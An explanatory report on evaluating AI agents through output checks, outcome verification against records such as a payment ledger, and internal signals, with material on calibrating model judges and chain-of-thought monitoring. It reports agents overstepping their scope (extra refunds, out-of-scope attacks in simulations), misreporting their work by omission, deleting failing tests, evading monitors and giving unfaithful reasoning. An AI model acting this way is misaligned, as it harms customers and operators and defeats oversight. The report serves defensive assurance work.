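# Layered assurance for AI systems: combining output checks, outcome verification and internal signals

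## The three layers and the claims each can support

Layered assurance judges an AI system by three kinds of evidence: what the system produced, what changed in the world as a result, and what happened inside the model while it ran. The system is usually built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which generates text one small piece (a token) at a time. Many such systems can now take actions as well as generate text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. It works through a task by requesting a tool call, receiving the result, and continuing from there until it stops.

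Testing was simpler when AI systems only answered questions. Lee (2026), in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, compares the older practice to a spreadsheet with columns for prompt, response, label and score. An agent can fail in ways that would not show up in such a spreadsheet, even if someone read the final answer more carefully. Lee mentions a coding agent whose patch passes the tests because the agent deleted the ones it could not pass, and a calendar agent that reports scheduling a meeting when the calendar has a duplicate or the wrong time zone.

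### Output, outcome and internals

Output is everything the system produces as text or data, including its answer, its report of its own work, its tool-call requests and any visible reasoning. Outcome is the state of the world after the system has acted, read from a source the system does not write to. Internals are the model's activations and any signals computed from them. Activations are the lists of numbers that a neural network passes from one stage of calculation to the next as it runs. Each layer consists of one of these three and the checks that use it.

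Every tool call involves both an output and an outcome. When a support agent attempts a refund, the model's output is a short structured text that names the refund tool, an account and an amount. The payment service then carries out the request, rejects it or times out, and the outcome is the entry it writes in its ledger. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent may finish by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

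The source used to verify an outcome must be one the agent cannot write to directly. A log that an agent keeps of its own actions is more output, however official it looks. A ledger qualifies as a source for outcome because the agent can cause entries in it but cannot compose or edit them. If the agent had write access to the ledger table, the operator would have to use the bank's records instead.

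Unlike the evidence in the other two layers, internal signals are not produced for a reader. They are also the hardest to get. Lee points out that a team calling a proprietary model through its interface receives text, tool calls and token counts, but no activations.

### Why chain of thought counts as output

Chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The model generates this text token by token, by the same process that produces the answer, but people often treat it as a view of the model's internals, and the vocabulary encourages this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes models that "produce a long internal chain of thought" before they respond. "Internal" seems to mean only that the text comes before the reply and is separate from it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence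 for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) sort what an observer can examine into four tiers by distance from the model's computation: activations, the raw reasoning text, a summary the provider releases in its place, and the explanation a user reads. They group the raw text with the final answer, as something the model produces.

It is also reasonable to read a chain of thought as evidence of how a model reached its answer. A hard problem can take more steps than the network can perform in computing a single token, and the written steps then carry part of the work forward. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) calls chain of thought a window into a model's decision-making, but says this depends on several conditions, including that the model needs the text for complex reasoning, that people can read it, and that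 it matches the computation behind the answer.

That match can fail in three ways. The model may reach an answer immediately and write the justification afterwards. It may need the extra tokens to compute the answer, while the words describe something else. Or the text may encode the real reasoning in word choices that look like ordinary prose to a reader. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) locates the computation in the model's internal states and treats the visible text as a verbalisation that may omit or distort what influenced the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which models omitted the true causes of their decisions, both in ordinary use and under deliberate interventions.

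Recent models strengthen the case for treating the chain of thought as output. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI says most of this evidence comes from tests with such instructions, and it has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. Even so, the chain of thought should be grouped with the model's other statements if the model can shape it to suit whoever reads it.

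A model's chain of thought can be very useful even though it counts as output. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's judgement that its chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would likely have caught the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. But when an answer and a chain of thought agree, the operator has two matching pieces of output and still no evidence from the model's internals. Often the operator sees only a summary of the chain of thought, because that is all the provider releases. Li and colleagues warn that a summary can drop the hedging and backtracking of the original and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

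Signals computed from activations do not necessarily reveal more than the text does. Li and colleagues recorded activations while a model reread its own analysis of computer code, and trained probes (small classifiers) to detect which reasoning steps the analysis contained. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text performed comparably, so the probes, though they used internal signals, showed no clear advantage in that experiment.

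### The refund example and its three claims

Bosch (2026), in *You Cannot Inspect an AI System Into Trustworthiness*, imagines a support agent asked to refund one customer. The agent issues the refund, finds two other accounts that seem to have the same billing error, and refunds those too. Its summary accurately reports the requested refund but omits the other two. The underlying model had passed every evaluation. Nobody finds the extra payments until three weeks later, when the company reconciles its books against what it meant to pay.

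The case is hypothetical, but evaluators do look for failures of this type. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, lists processing the wrong refund, falsely claiming an action and exceeding permitted boundaries among the ways autonomous systems go wrong. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports a more general measure of overreach, from a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra 0%. OpenAI designed the test itself, after the Hugging Face incident, so the results are little evidence about refunds, but the 48% rate is evidence that overreach occurs outside hypothetical cases.

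An operator could want to assert three things about Bosch's agent:

- Claim A: its replies and reports are accurate and within policy.
- Claim B: the ledger changed as authorised and nowhere else.
- Claim C: it is not concealing aims or actions.

A bad run is an execution of the system that breaks a stated claim about the system, whether or not any check flags the run. A run can therefore be bad relative to one claim but not another. Bosch's run breaks claim B, but it doesn't break claim A if claim A covers only the truth of what the agent wrote.

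A check's miss rate is the share of bad runs that it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 refund runs and finds that 20 of them broke claim B. If a check had passed 5 of those 20, its miss rate is 25%. If it had also flagged 49 of the 980 good runs, its false alarm rate is 5%. Good runs are so much more common that only 15 of the check's 64 flags were on bad runs, even though both rates sound tolerable. The miss rate is usually harder to measure, because the operator needs another way to find the bad runs that the check passed, such as the reconciliation in Bosch's story.

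Both rates also depend on where the operator sets the threshold between a pass and a flag. Li and colleagues had a jury of language models grade security analyses, giving it the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. Human reviewers had judged 34 of the analyses incorrect, and the jury labelled 4 of those 34 "incorrect". The jury used a middle label, "partially correct", more than twice as often as the humans did. An operator who flagged only the analyses labelled "incorrect" would have had a miss rate of 88%. Flagging those labelled "partially correct" as well would presumably have lowered the miss rate and sent more sound analyses back for review.

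### What each layer contributes

Output bears most directly on claim A. A reviewer, human or automated, can compare the agent's summary with the refund policy and the customer's request. In the example everything matches, so the reviewer passes the summary. Whether that counts as a miss depends on how the operator wrote the claim. If policy requires the agent to list every payment it made, the summary breaks claim A. But a reviewer who has only the summary cannot tell, because the same words could be a complete report of one refund or an incomplete report of three.

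The output layer includes the agent's tool-call requests as well as its summary, and Bosch's agent presumably sent three. A check that compared those requests with the single authorised refund would have flagged the run the same day. So the output layer misses the extra refunds only if the operator limits it to checking prose, which is common but avoidable. Singapore AISI recommends measuring the consistency between what an agent does and what it claims to have done. Requests are still weak support for claim B, since a request can fail, a retry after a timeout can pay twice, and one call to a script can move money in fifty accounts.

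Claim B needs the outcome layer, and the outcome check has to cover the claim's last three words, "and nowhere else". Anthropic's guide includes a sample evaluation for a support agent handling a refund. The sample requires that the ticket end up resolved and the refund processed, and that the agent verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation, all within ten turns. Bosch's agent could meet all of these conditions, because the state check looks for the expected refund and nothing in the sample checks for unexpected ones. Anthropic offers the sample as an illustration, so this is not a criticism of its practice, but an operator who copied it would have an outcome check with the same gap as the agent's summary.

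A full comparison of the ledger with the authorised payments would close the gap. Bosch favours this sort of check because it is a plain comparison and doesn't rely on a second model whose judgement might also be wrong. The three-week delay in his story comes from the reconciliation schedule, and the same comparison would have worked an hour after the run. The ledger cannot show whether the agent told the customer the truth about when the money would arrive, or why it paid the other two accounts.

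Claim C concerns motive. Comparing output with outcome exposes concealed actions, since the ledger has three refunds and the summary has only one, but it does not reveal whether the agent hid the other two or merely answered the question put to it. The comparison provides even less evidence about concealed aims. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it. They argue that behavioural evidence can show that a capability is present or put bounds on bias, but cannot show that deception or a hidden objective is absent.

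*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises the argument. If a second model matches a safe model's behaviour on every history of inputs and actions that an evaluation covers, no analysis of those inputs and outputs can distinguish the two. Evaluators may be able to distinguish them by adding activations to the record, but only if the two models' internal states follow different probability distributions for some of those histories. The paper does not claim that this condition always holds or that current tools could exploit it reliably.

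Researchers can deliberately build small cases of the problem. *Telling FIBS* (2026) starts with multiple-choice questions on which a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, then adds a hint that pushes the model towards a different one. The experimenters keep only responses that do not mention the answer key. In these responses the model contradicts its own settled answer, and no reader could tell from the transcript.

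Internals are the most direct evidence for claim C, but there is disagreement about whether they should be required before deployment. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) argues for calibrated verification of each use instead. In the refund example, internals might contribute nothing. By Bosch's account, the agent was trying to help and went beyond its instructions. A deception probe could correctly give a low reading throughout the run, because claim C would be true. An operator who took that reading to mean the ledger was correct would have missed both extra refunds.

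### Similar schemes

The three-way division is a working convention that sorts evidence by whether it comes from the system's own products, a record the system does not write, or a measurement of the model. Anthropic's guide instead distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. Its transcript is slightly broader than output because it also includes tool replies, and the scheme does not cover internals. The guide says that no single evaluation layer catches every issue, but its "layers" are methods such as automated tests, production monitoring and human review, any of which might use evidence from output or outcome.

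Mitiga's *The Logs We've Never Had* (2026), a security vendor's blog post from July, divides the data an operator could log into what an agent says, does and thinks. This division is the closest to the three layers used here. The important difference is that Mitiga puts tool calls under "does", together with file writes and the audit trail. That makes sense for a security team hunting intruders, because a tool call is the moment to intervene. For claim B, however, it fails to separate the request for a payment from the payment itself. "Thinks" is also a strong word for what internal signals show. Mitiga cautions that a signal for "blackmail" while an agent reads a phishing report may only mean that the agent understood the report.

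Red Hat, the enterprise software company, credits Lee with five surfaces for evaluation: output, trace, memory, environment and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations).

| Evidence from a run | Layer | Anthropic | Mitiga | Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the customer | Output | Transcript | Says | Output |
| Chain of thought | Output | Transcript | Says | Trace |
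| Request to the refund tool | Output | Transcript | Does | Trace |
| New ledger entry | Outcome | Outcome | Does | Environment |
| Activations | Internals | None | Thinks | Mechanistic interpretability |

Lee's separate surface for memory covers notes and files that an agent saves and reads again in later runs. Such notes are output by the definitions above, because the system writes them, but Lee has good reason to treat them separately, since they can carry a mistake into later runs. The refund agent, for example, could save a note that accounts with this billing error qualify for a refund, and later runs could act on it. The boundaries between surfaces are not firm even within this one scheme, as Red Hat's version lists database state as evidence under output and database changes under environment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses only two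 headings, outcome signals and process signals, with the latter including breaches of constraints and the completeness of the trace.

A different division into layers suits some jobs better. An engineer who wants to find the step where a two-hundred-step run went wrong will learn more from Lee's trace, which records the change of state at every step, than from comparing the final report with the final ledger.

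## Checking the output

Operators usually check the output first because it is always available. The checks range from a few lines of code to a person reading the whole transcript. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least work and save the more demanding ones for cases the simpler checks can't settle.

### Rules, source documents and classifiers

Format and range rules are ordinary code that takes a structured output, such as the refund agent's tool-call request, and returns a pass or a fail. SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, an engineering practice guide, recommends checking that an output has the required format, contains plausible values, and follows business rules that the operator should not trust the model to enforce on itself. For the refund agent, one rule could reject any amount above the original charge, and another could reject any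 account other than the one on the ticket. If the second rule had run before the payment service received the request, it would have stopped both extra refunds in Bosch's example.

Rules miss outputs that are well formed but wrong. A refund of 40 to the right account passes even if the company owed the customer only 14. SE-ML gives no measured miss rates, and a general figure would mean little because the rate depends on which rules the operator wrote. The guide also advises keeping the checking code separate from the model, so that one faulty update cannot break both, and logging every result with the input, output, model version and time. Logging the passes matters because they include the errors the rules missed.

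A comparison with source documents checks the agent's reply against the material it should rest on, here the refund policy and the customer's ticket, and returns the statements that the documents contradict or don't support. If the agent promises the money in three days and the policy allows ten, the comparison should catch the error. It mostly misses omissions, because the documents can support every sentence of an incomplete reply, and it mostly misses errors in the documents themselves. Code can match figures and quotations, but comparing looser wording requires a language model, which makes the comparison a kind of model judge.

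A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples to score text for one property, such as abusive language or leaked personal data. It needs little enough compute to run on every reply. It tends to miss failures unlike its training examples. For example, a classifier trained on rude or off-policy replies is unlikely to flag a polite report that is accurate but leaves out two payments.

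### A second model as judge

A model judge is a language model that receives the output, grading instructions and often a reference answer, and returns a verdict or score, usually with a written reason. It can answer questions that nobody could put into code, such as whether a reply would mislead a customer. *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Elena Kvochko, the founder of Trustguard AI, compares checking to a newsroom, with one agent as the writer and another as an editor whose only job is to find the writer's mistakes. Kvochko added that the two should be separate systems.

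The judge also makes mistakes, but operators often report its verdicts as if it didn't. They usually report the share of outputs that the judge passed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge that passes everything produces a perfect score regardless of how many outputs are correct. Their less extreme example is a judge that passes 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its score overstates a system's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

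### Calibrating the judge

The operator can remedy this by labeling a sample of runs by hand, running the judge on the same sample, and counting how often the two agree. Bad runs are rare in ordinary traffic, so most operators will have to collect them from past incidents or create them by planting errors. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Hand label | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
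|---|---|---|---|
| Bad run | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Good run | 30 | 270 | 300 |

The judge's miss rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%, and its false alarm rate is 30 out of 300, or 10%. Now suppose the judge looks at 10,000 live runs and flags 1,140 of them, which is 11.4%. Some of those flags are false alarms, and some bad runs have no flag. The flagged share equals the bad runs caught plus the good runs wrongly flagged, and solving that equation for the share of bad runs gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

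bad-run rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

Here the failure rate is (0.114 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10), or 2%. So about 200 of the 10,000 runs were bad, the judge flagged about 160 of them, and the other 980 flags were false alarms. An operator who took the raw 11.4% as the failure rate would have overestimated it nearly sixfold.

The 95% confidence interval for the 2% estimate runs from zero to about 6.4%, using a formula from Lee and colleagues that allows for uncertainty in both the hand-labelled sample and the live runs. Nearly all of that width comes from having measured the false alarm rate on only 300 good runs, so judging another 100,000 live runs would hardly narrow it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the general point that more automated verdicts cannot remove the uncertainty in the calibration. It also warns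 against summarising a judge by its overall accuracy. The invented judge is right on about 90% of live runs, while a useless judge that passed everything would be right on 98%.

An operator who only wants to estimate how often the system fails may not need the judge. Labelling 400 random live runs by hand would estimate the 2% failure rate to within about 1.5 percentage points, much more precisely than the judge did with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when a calibrated judge gives a better estimate than using the labels directly. At a 2% failure rate, the judge would have to be right about 98% of the time on both good and bad runs. They tested seven current judges against their condition using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. None met it, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier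 benchmark, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini did meet it. When failures are rare, a judge is therefore useful mainly for identifying particular runs that deserve a closer look.

That use depends on the miss rate, which 100 bad runs narrow only to between about 13% and 29%. For the tightest estimate of the overall failure rate, the allocation rule that Lee and colleagues derive would divide the 400 labels between roughly 60 bad runs and 340 good ones. Someone who needs to know how often the judge misses bad runs would want more bad runs than that. They should also resemble the bad runs that occur in practice, because a judge that catches crude planted errors may miss subtler real ones.

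Most judges can return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for flagging a run. Suppose a lower threshold makes the invented judge flag 92 of the 100 bad runs and 75 of the 300 good ones, so the miss rate falls to 8% and the false alarm rate rises to 25%. In the live traffic, the judge would catch 24 more bad runs and raise 1,494 more flags, so each extra catch requires about 62 more reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the cost of a missed refund compares with the cost of a reviewer's time. The operator should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled sample and measure the error rates on the rest, because a threshold tuned to a sample will look better on that sample than it is.

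The calibration may no longer hold if either the judge or the agent's model changes. If the judge changes, the operator can run the new one on the existing labelled runs and recount its errors. A change to the agent's model may require new labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares two correction methods. The Rogan–Gladen correction can carry over to a new model if the judge's error rates stay the same, while PPI++ generally needs fresh labels for every model. Assuming stable error rates without checking would be risky. OpenAI found that on one set of coding tasks a monitor did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, even when the reasoning texts compared were short and similar in length. OpenAI attributes this mostly to the monitor's decision threshold and partly to Astra's more ambiguous wording. An operator should therefore label at least a modest new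 sample whenever the agent's model changes.

### Judges that favour their own family

Error rates can also shift with the model because judges may prefer text from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download): Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from every family compared the answers from every pair of families, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own text. Each family's answers got more support from the judge of the same family than from the other three judges. The advantage ranged from 3.4 percentage points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, averaging 6.7.

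They compared different judges on the same family's answers, which matters because the more obvious method, measuring how much a judge prefers its own family to the others, confuses bias with quality. By that method, Qwen looked strongly biased and Yi almost neutral, largely because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. For judges that grade their own responses, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses the same problem by comparing their scores with separate "gold" judgments of quality.

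Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Awuni and colleagues found that a judge assigned, on average, about twice the probability per token to text from its own family, and that adjusting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. They do not claim that familiarity causes the preference.

A larger problem in the same experiment was that swapping the order of two answers changed the judges' choice of winner 55.4% of the time, and Gemma's 78.8% of the time. A judge that tossed a coin would reverse itself on half the pairs, so random error alone can't account for these rates. Running each comparison in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie removes the pure position effect, but it also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs.

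Other measurements of family and self-preference differ in size and even direction. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its Gemma and LLaMA judges favoured their own families by 3.80% and 2.63%, while Qwen marked its own family down by 2.78%. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, and found differences from −38% to +90%. The tasks and measures differ too much to combine the results. The family experiments also asked models to choose between two answers, and a pass or fail against a written refund policy may be less prone to this bias. The evidence is good enough to justify picking a judge from a different family, which is easy to do, but it doesn't provide a number that could replace calibration. A judge from another family can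 still share errors with the model it grades.

### Reviewing the chain of thought

In chain-of-thought review, a monitor, usually another model, reads the agent's reasoning, with or without its actions, and answers a specific question about the run, such as whether the agent went beyond its instructions. The reasoning may reveal a plan before the agent acts on it, or a motive that isn't clear from the action alone. Bosch's agent could well have written that two other accounts had the same error and that it would refund them too, which would have given a monitor good reason to flag the run.

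OpenAI tests how much the reasoning text helps by having one model do a task and a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what the first one did. The question can be about whether a planted hint changed the answer, which steps the first model took, or a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding test. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answers with the truth. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors also did better with the reasoning when the models they monitored pass each token through the same layers several times, and so do more of their computation before writing anything.

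Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it matches the real causes of the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes this from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can use the text to tell if the model is doing something dangerous. The argument for monitorability is that some harmful actions need a good deal of reasoning, so a model that carries one out has to write at least that part down in a readable form. The text could still leave out some of what influenced the answer.

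The standard test of faithfulness uses planted hints, as *Telling FIBS* does. If a model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint was a cause of the answer, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In an early test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint over 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs. The share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, from only 35.5% for consistency hints to 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user.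 A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers are also much shorter and have less room for it. Either way, a reviewer who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

These percentages depend heavily on how the cases are classified. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A judge has to decide whether a text "acknowledges" a hint, and that judge needs the same calibration as any other.

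Other evidence is more favourable. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether a second model predicts the first model's answers to similar questions better when it sees the first model's explanation. If it does, the explanation carries information about how the first model behaves, even if it is incomplete. The hint test covers only reasoning written after the answer was settled, which is one of three ways a chain of thought can fail to match the computation. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend a suite of tests. Altering the reasoning and checking whether performance drops can show whether the model was using its content, and rewording it can show whether the exact phrasing carried hidden information. Davies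 and Bearman found no leading developer that reports the full suite.

Measurements from one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in OpenAI's alignment tests, and says the findings show the need for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

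The decrease also appears in tests where nobody asked the model to hide anything. Most of it comes from Astra writing shorter, less informative reasoning, and more often writing almost none. When Astra's reasoning is longer, its gap with Sol mostly disappears. The gap remains on two sets of tasks, where Astra gives a seemingly independent rationale for an answer that the experimenters' intervention had shifted. Monitors that saw only actions did somewhat better on Astra than on Sol, although OpenAI says some of that gain reflects quirks of the tests.

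If the interface returns the reasoning texts, an operator can watch for the most common problem, missing or very short reasoning, by tracking how long the texts are and how many are empty. When a check finds nothing wrong in a nearly empty text, the result should not count as evidence of safety. The trend toward less monitorable reasoning may not be permanent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that restored monitorability in deliberately degraded models and improved it in ordinary ones. However, the method has to be applied during training, so only the provider can use it on a proprietary model.

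### Human review

A human reviewer can label anything the operator chooses to show them and give reasons, often including a problem that the instructions didn't anticipate. But reviewers have limited time. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) describes a "validation burden" in AI-assisted software work, where models produce material faster than people can review it. Gregor Stewart, the chief AI officer of the security company SentinelOne, made a similar complaint on the panel that Oreskovic covered, saying that with so much work to audit, "you can't truly be accountable".

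People also disagree with each other. Awuni and colleagues had researchers label 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The two researchers whose labels were kept agreed on 266 pairs (66.5%), which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.482, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Choosing the better of two answers is more a matter of taste than checking a refund against a policy, so agreement should be higher for the refund agent, but the operator should have two people label part of the calibration sample to check. If they often disagree, the written claim is probably too vague, and the verdicts of a judge calibrated on their labels can be no more certain than the labels themselves.

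Since people can't read everything, their time is best spent on the calibration sample, flagged runs and a random selection of passed runs. Only the random selection can reveal misses in live traffic, and finding them is slow. With the invented judge above, about 40 of the 8,860 passed runs are bad, so a reviewer who reads 200 of them should expect to find about one bad run.

### The refund agent's report

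Even a judge with a very low miss rate would pass the report that Bosch's agent wrote if it had only that report to check, and so would a careful person. Both would be right to pass it, because the agent issued the requested refund and its report of that refund is true.

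## Verifying the outcome

An operator can find the two extra refunds by comparing the ledger before and after the run. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers and robots, says that verification needs evidence of what happened and an independently specified account of what should have happened. That account is often missing. Most companies have a ledger, but fewer have a written list of what an agent may change in it during one run.

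### Comparing the ledger before and after

For the refund agent, the procedure has five steps:

1. Before the run, save a copy of the ledger.
2. Write down the permitted changes, using the ticket and the refund policy. Here the only one is a refund of 40 to account 1041.
3. After the run, read the ledger again from the payment service's own records, which the agent cannot edit.
4. List every entry that is new, altered or missing, and match each to a permitted change.
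5. Compare the agent's report with the permitted changes and with the entries found in step 4.

With invented amounts, Bosch's example gives this result:

| Account | Refunds before | Refunds after | Permitted change | Agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2203 | 0 | 25 | None | No mention |
| 3518 | 0 | 60 | None | No mention |
| All others | 11,200 | 11,200 | None | No mention |

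A check that looks up only account 1041 finds the expected refund of 40 and passes the run. Comparing the whole ledger reveals another 85 in refunds, paid to two accounts that nobody had authorised the agent to touch. Comparing totals would also have worked here, because refunds rose by 125 and the ticket allowed 40, but it would miss errors that cancel out, such as a refund to account 2203 that the agent then reversed. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, counts verified harm even if the agent later restores what it damaged. An operator who wants to apply the same rule has to compare individual entries, because a balance doesn't show whether a payment was made and then reversed.

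The list of permitted changes should include the side effects of a legitimate action. A refund may also close the ticket, email the customer and adjust a tax record, and a list that omits these changes will produce a false alarm on every good run. The agent shouldn't write the list, because it could then authorise its own overreach.

On a live ledger, other agents and staff issue refunds during the same hour. The payment service can stamp each entry with the ID of the run that requested it, so the operator knows which run to examine. But checking only the entries with this run's stamp would miss any payment the agent made through another route. It is safer to require an authorisation for every new entry, whoever caused it, and use the stamps to trace any that lack authorisation.

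An agent can also change systems other than the ledger. *MobileGym* (2026), a simulated phone environment, stores the whole state of the phone as structured data, so it can compare everything and report any change outside the expected result as an unexpected side effect. No company can take such a snapshot of all its live systems, but the operator can list each system that the agent's credentials allow it to write to and run a comparison on each. If that list is too long to check, the agent probably has more access than it needs.

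The operator uses step 5 to identify how a run failed. Bosch's agent reported one refund and made three. If it had reported all three, the run would still have broken claim B, but the operator would have learned of the problem from the agent. If the agent reports a refund that isn't in the ledger, the run breaks claim A, and a customer is waiting for a refund that was never made.

### Side effects that a task check misses

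In programming, a postcondition specifies the requested change, and a frame condition requires everything else to stay the same. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tested whether two benchmarks for agents enforce the frame condition. One task in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, is to send a payment request to each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, which created a fourth request and an extra notification, and AppWorld's tests still passed the run. The tests don't count the requests and match them to expected shares only by recipient, so the duplicate matches the same share as the original.

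A check for whether account 1041 has a refund of 40 has the same gap, since it still passes if the agent paid twice. Abrich repaired AppWorld's tests by adding a count, and the repaired tests rejected all six runs with a duplicate and passed all six correct runs. But in an archived run on a related task, adding songs to a queue, an agent also started playing music, and both the original and the repaired tests passed the run.

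WorkArena, a set of browser tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, failed for a different reason. It relies on a script in the web page to detect changes to fields outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which erases the script's record. When Abrich called the check once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs with an extra field filled in.

Neither benchmark had a confirmed miss when Abrich planted omissions or wrong values. The checks detected undone work much more reliably than extra work. Abrich wrote the planted errors after reading the checks' source code, so the results don't show how often such misses occur in practice, but agents do make these errors. They sometimes repeat a request when they can't tell whether the first one worked, and Abrich found 29 failed runs in AppWorld's own baseline results in which the agent had issued the same payment request twice.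 *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes an agent that created two problem records when the user had asked for one. The benchmark scored the run as a success because it checked only whether a matching record existed.

An operator can use Abrich's method to measure how often a refund check misses errors. The operator starts with a correct run on a test copy of the ledger, then plants one error at a time by repeating the refund, refunding a second account, changing the amount, or skipping the refund. Before counting a pass as a miss, the operator confirms that the planted error took effect. Abrich's repeated requests passed AppWorld's tests 39 times, but in 33 of those cases the repeat had added no counted change to the data.

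Some side effects are far more serious than a duplicate record. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra in which the model attacked software outside the scope of its assigned security test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on, in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. A grader that checked only whether the model had finished its task would have missed all of these attacks.

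Before Astra's public release, AISI tested it in a simulation that touched no live systems, with the classifiers that normally block attacks switched off. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target after AISI reworded the instructions to limit the test to a list of local components. AISI's main caveat is that a model may behave differently if it notices it is in a simulation. The rates therefore can't be applied to a deployed agent with its safeguards on, though AISI considers it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

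Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An operator should therefore set the list of permitted changes before the run and not let a vague message in the conversation extend it.

OpenAI's own test of overreach found none by Astra, reversing AISI's ranking of the two models. The tests differ in their tasks and conditions, so both results can be correct. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's figure might reasonably have concluded that Astra stays in scope, but it did not in AISI's simulations. A low rate of side effects on one set of tasks is weak evidence about another, so the operator also has to compare the state after each live run.

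### Outcomes that arrive late or cannot be undone

A refund can stay pending for days before the bank accepts or rejects it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a case in which an agent gave its final answer even though an explicit pending status visible at that step contradicted it. The operator can avoid this mistake by running the comparison twice, once within the hour to find unauthorised entries and again after the payment should have settled.

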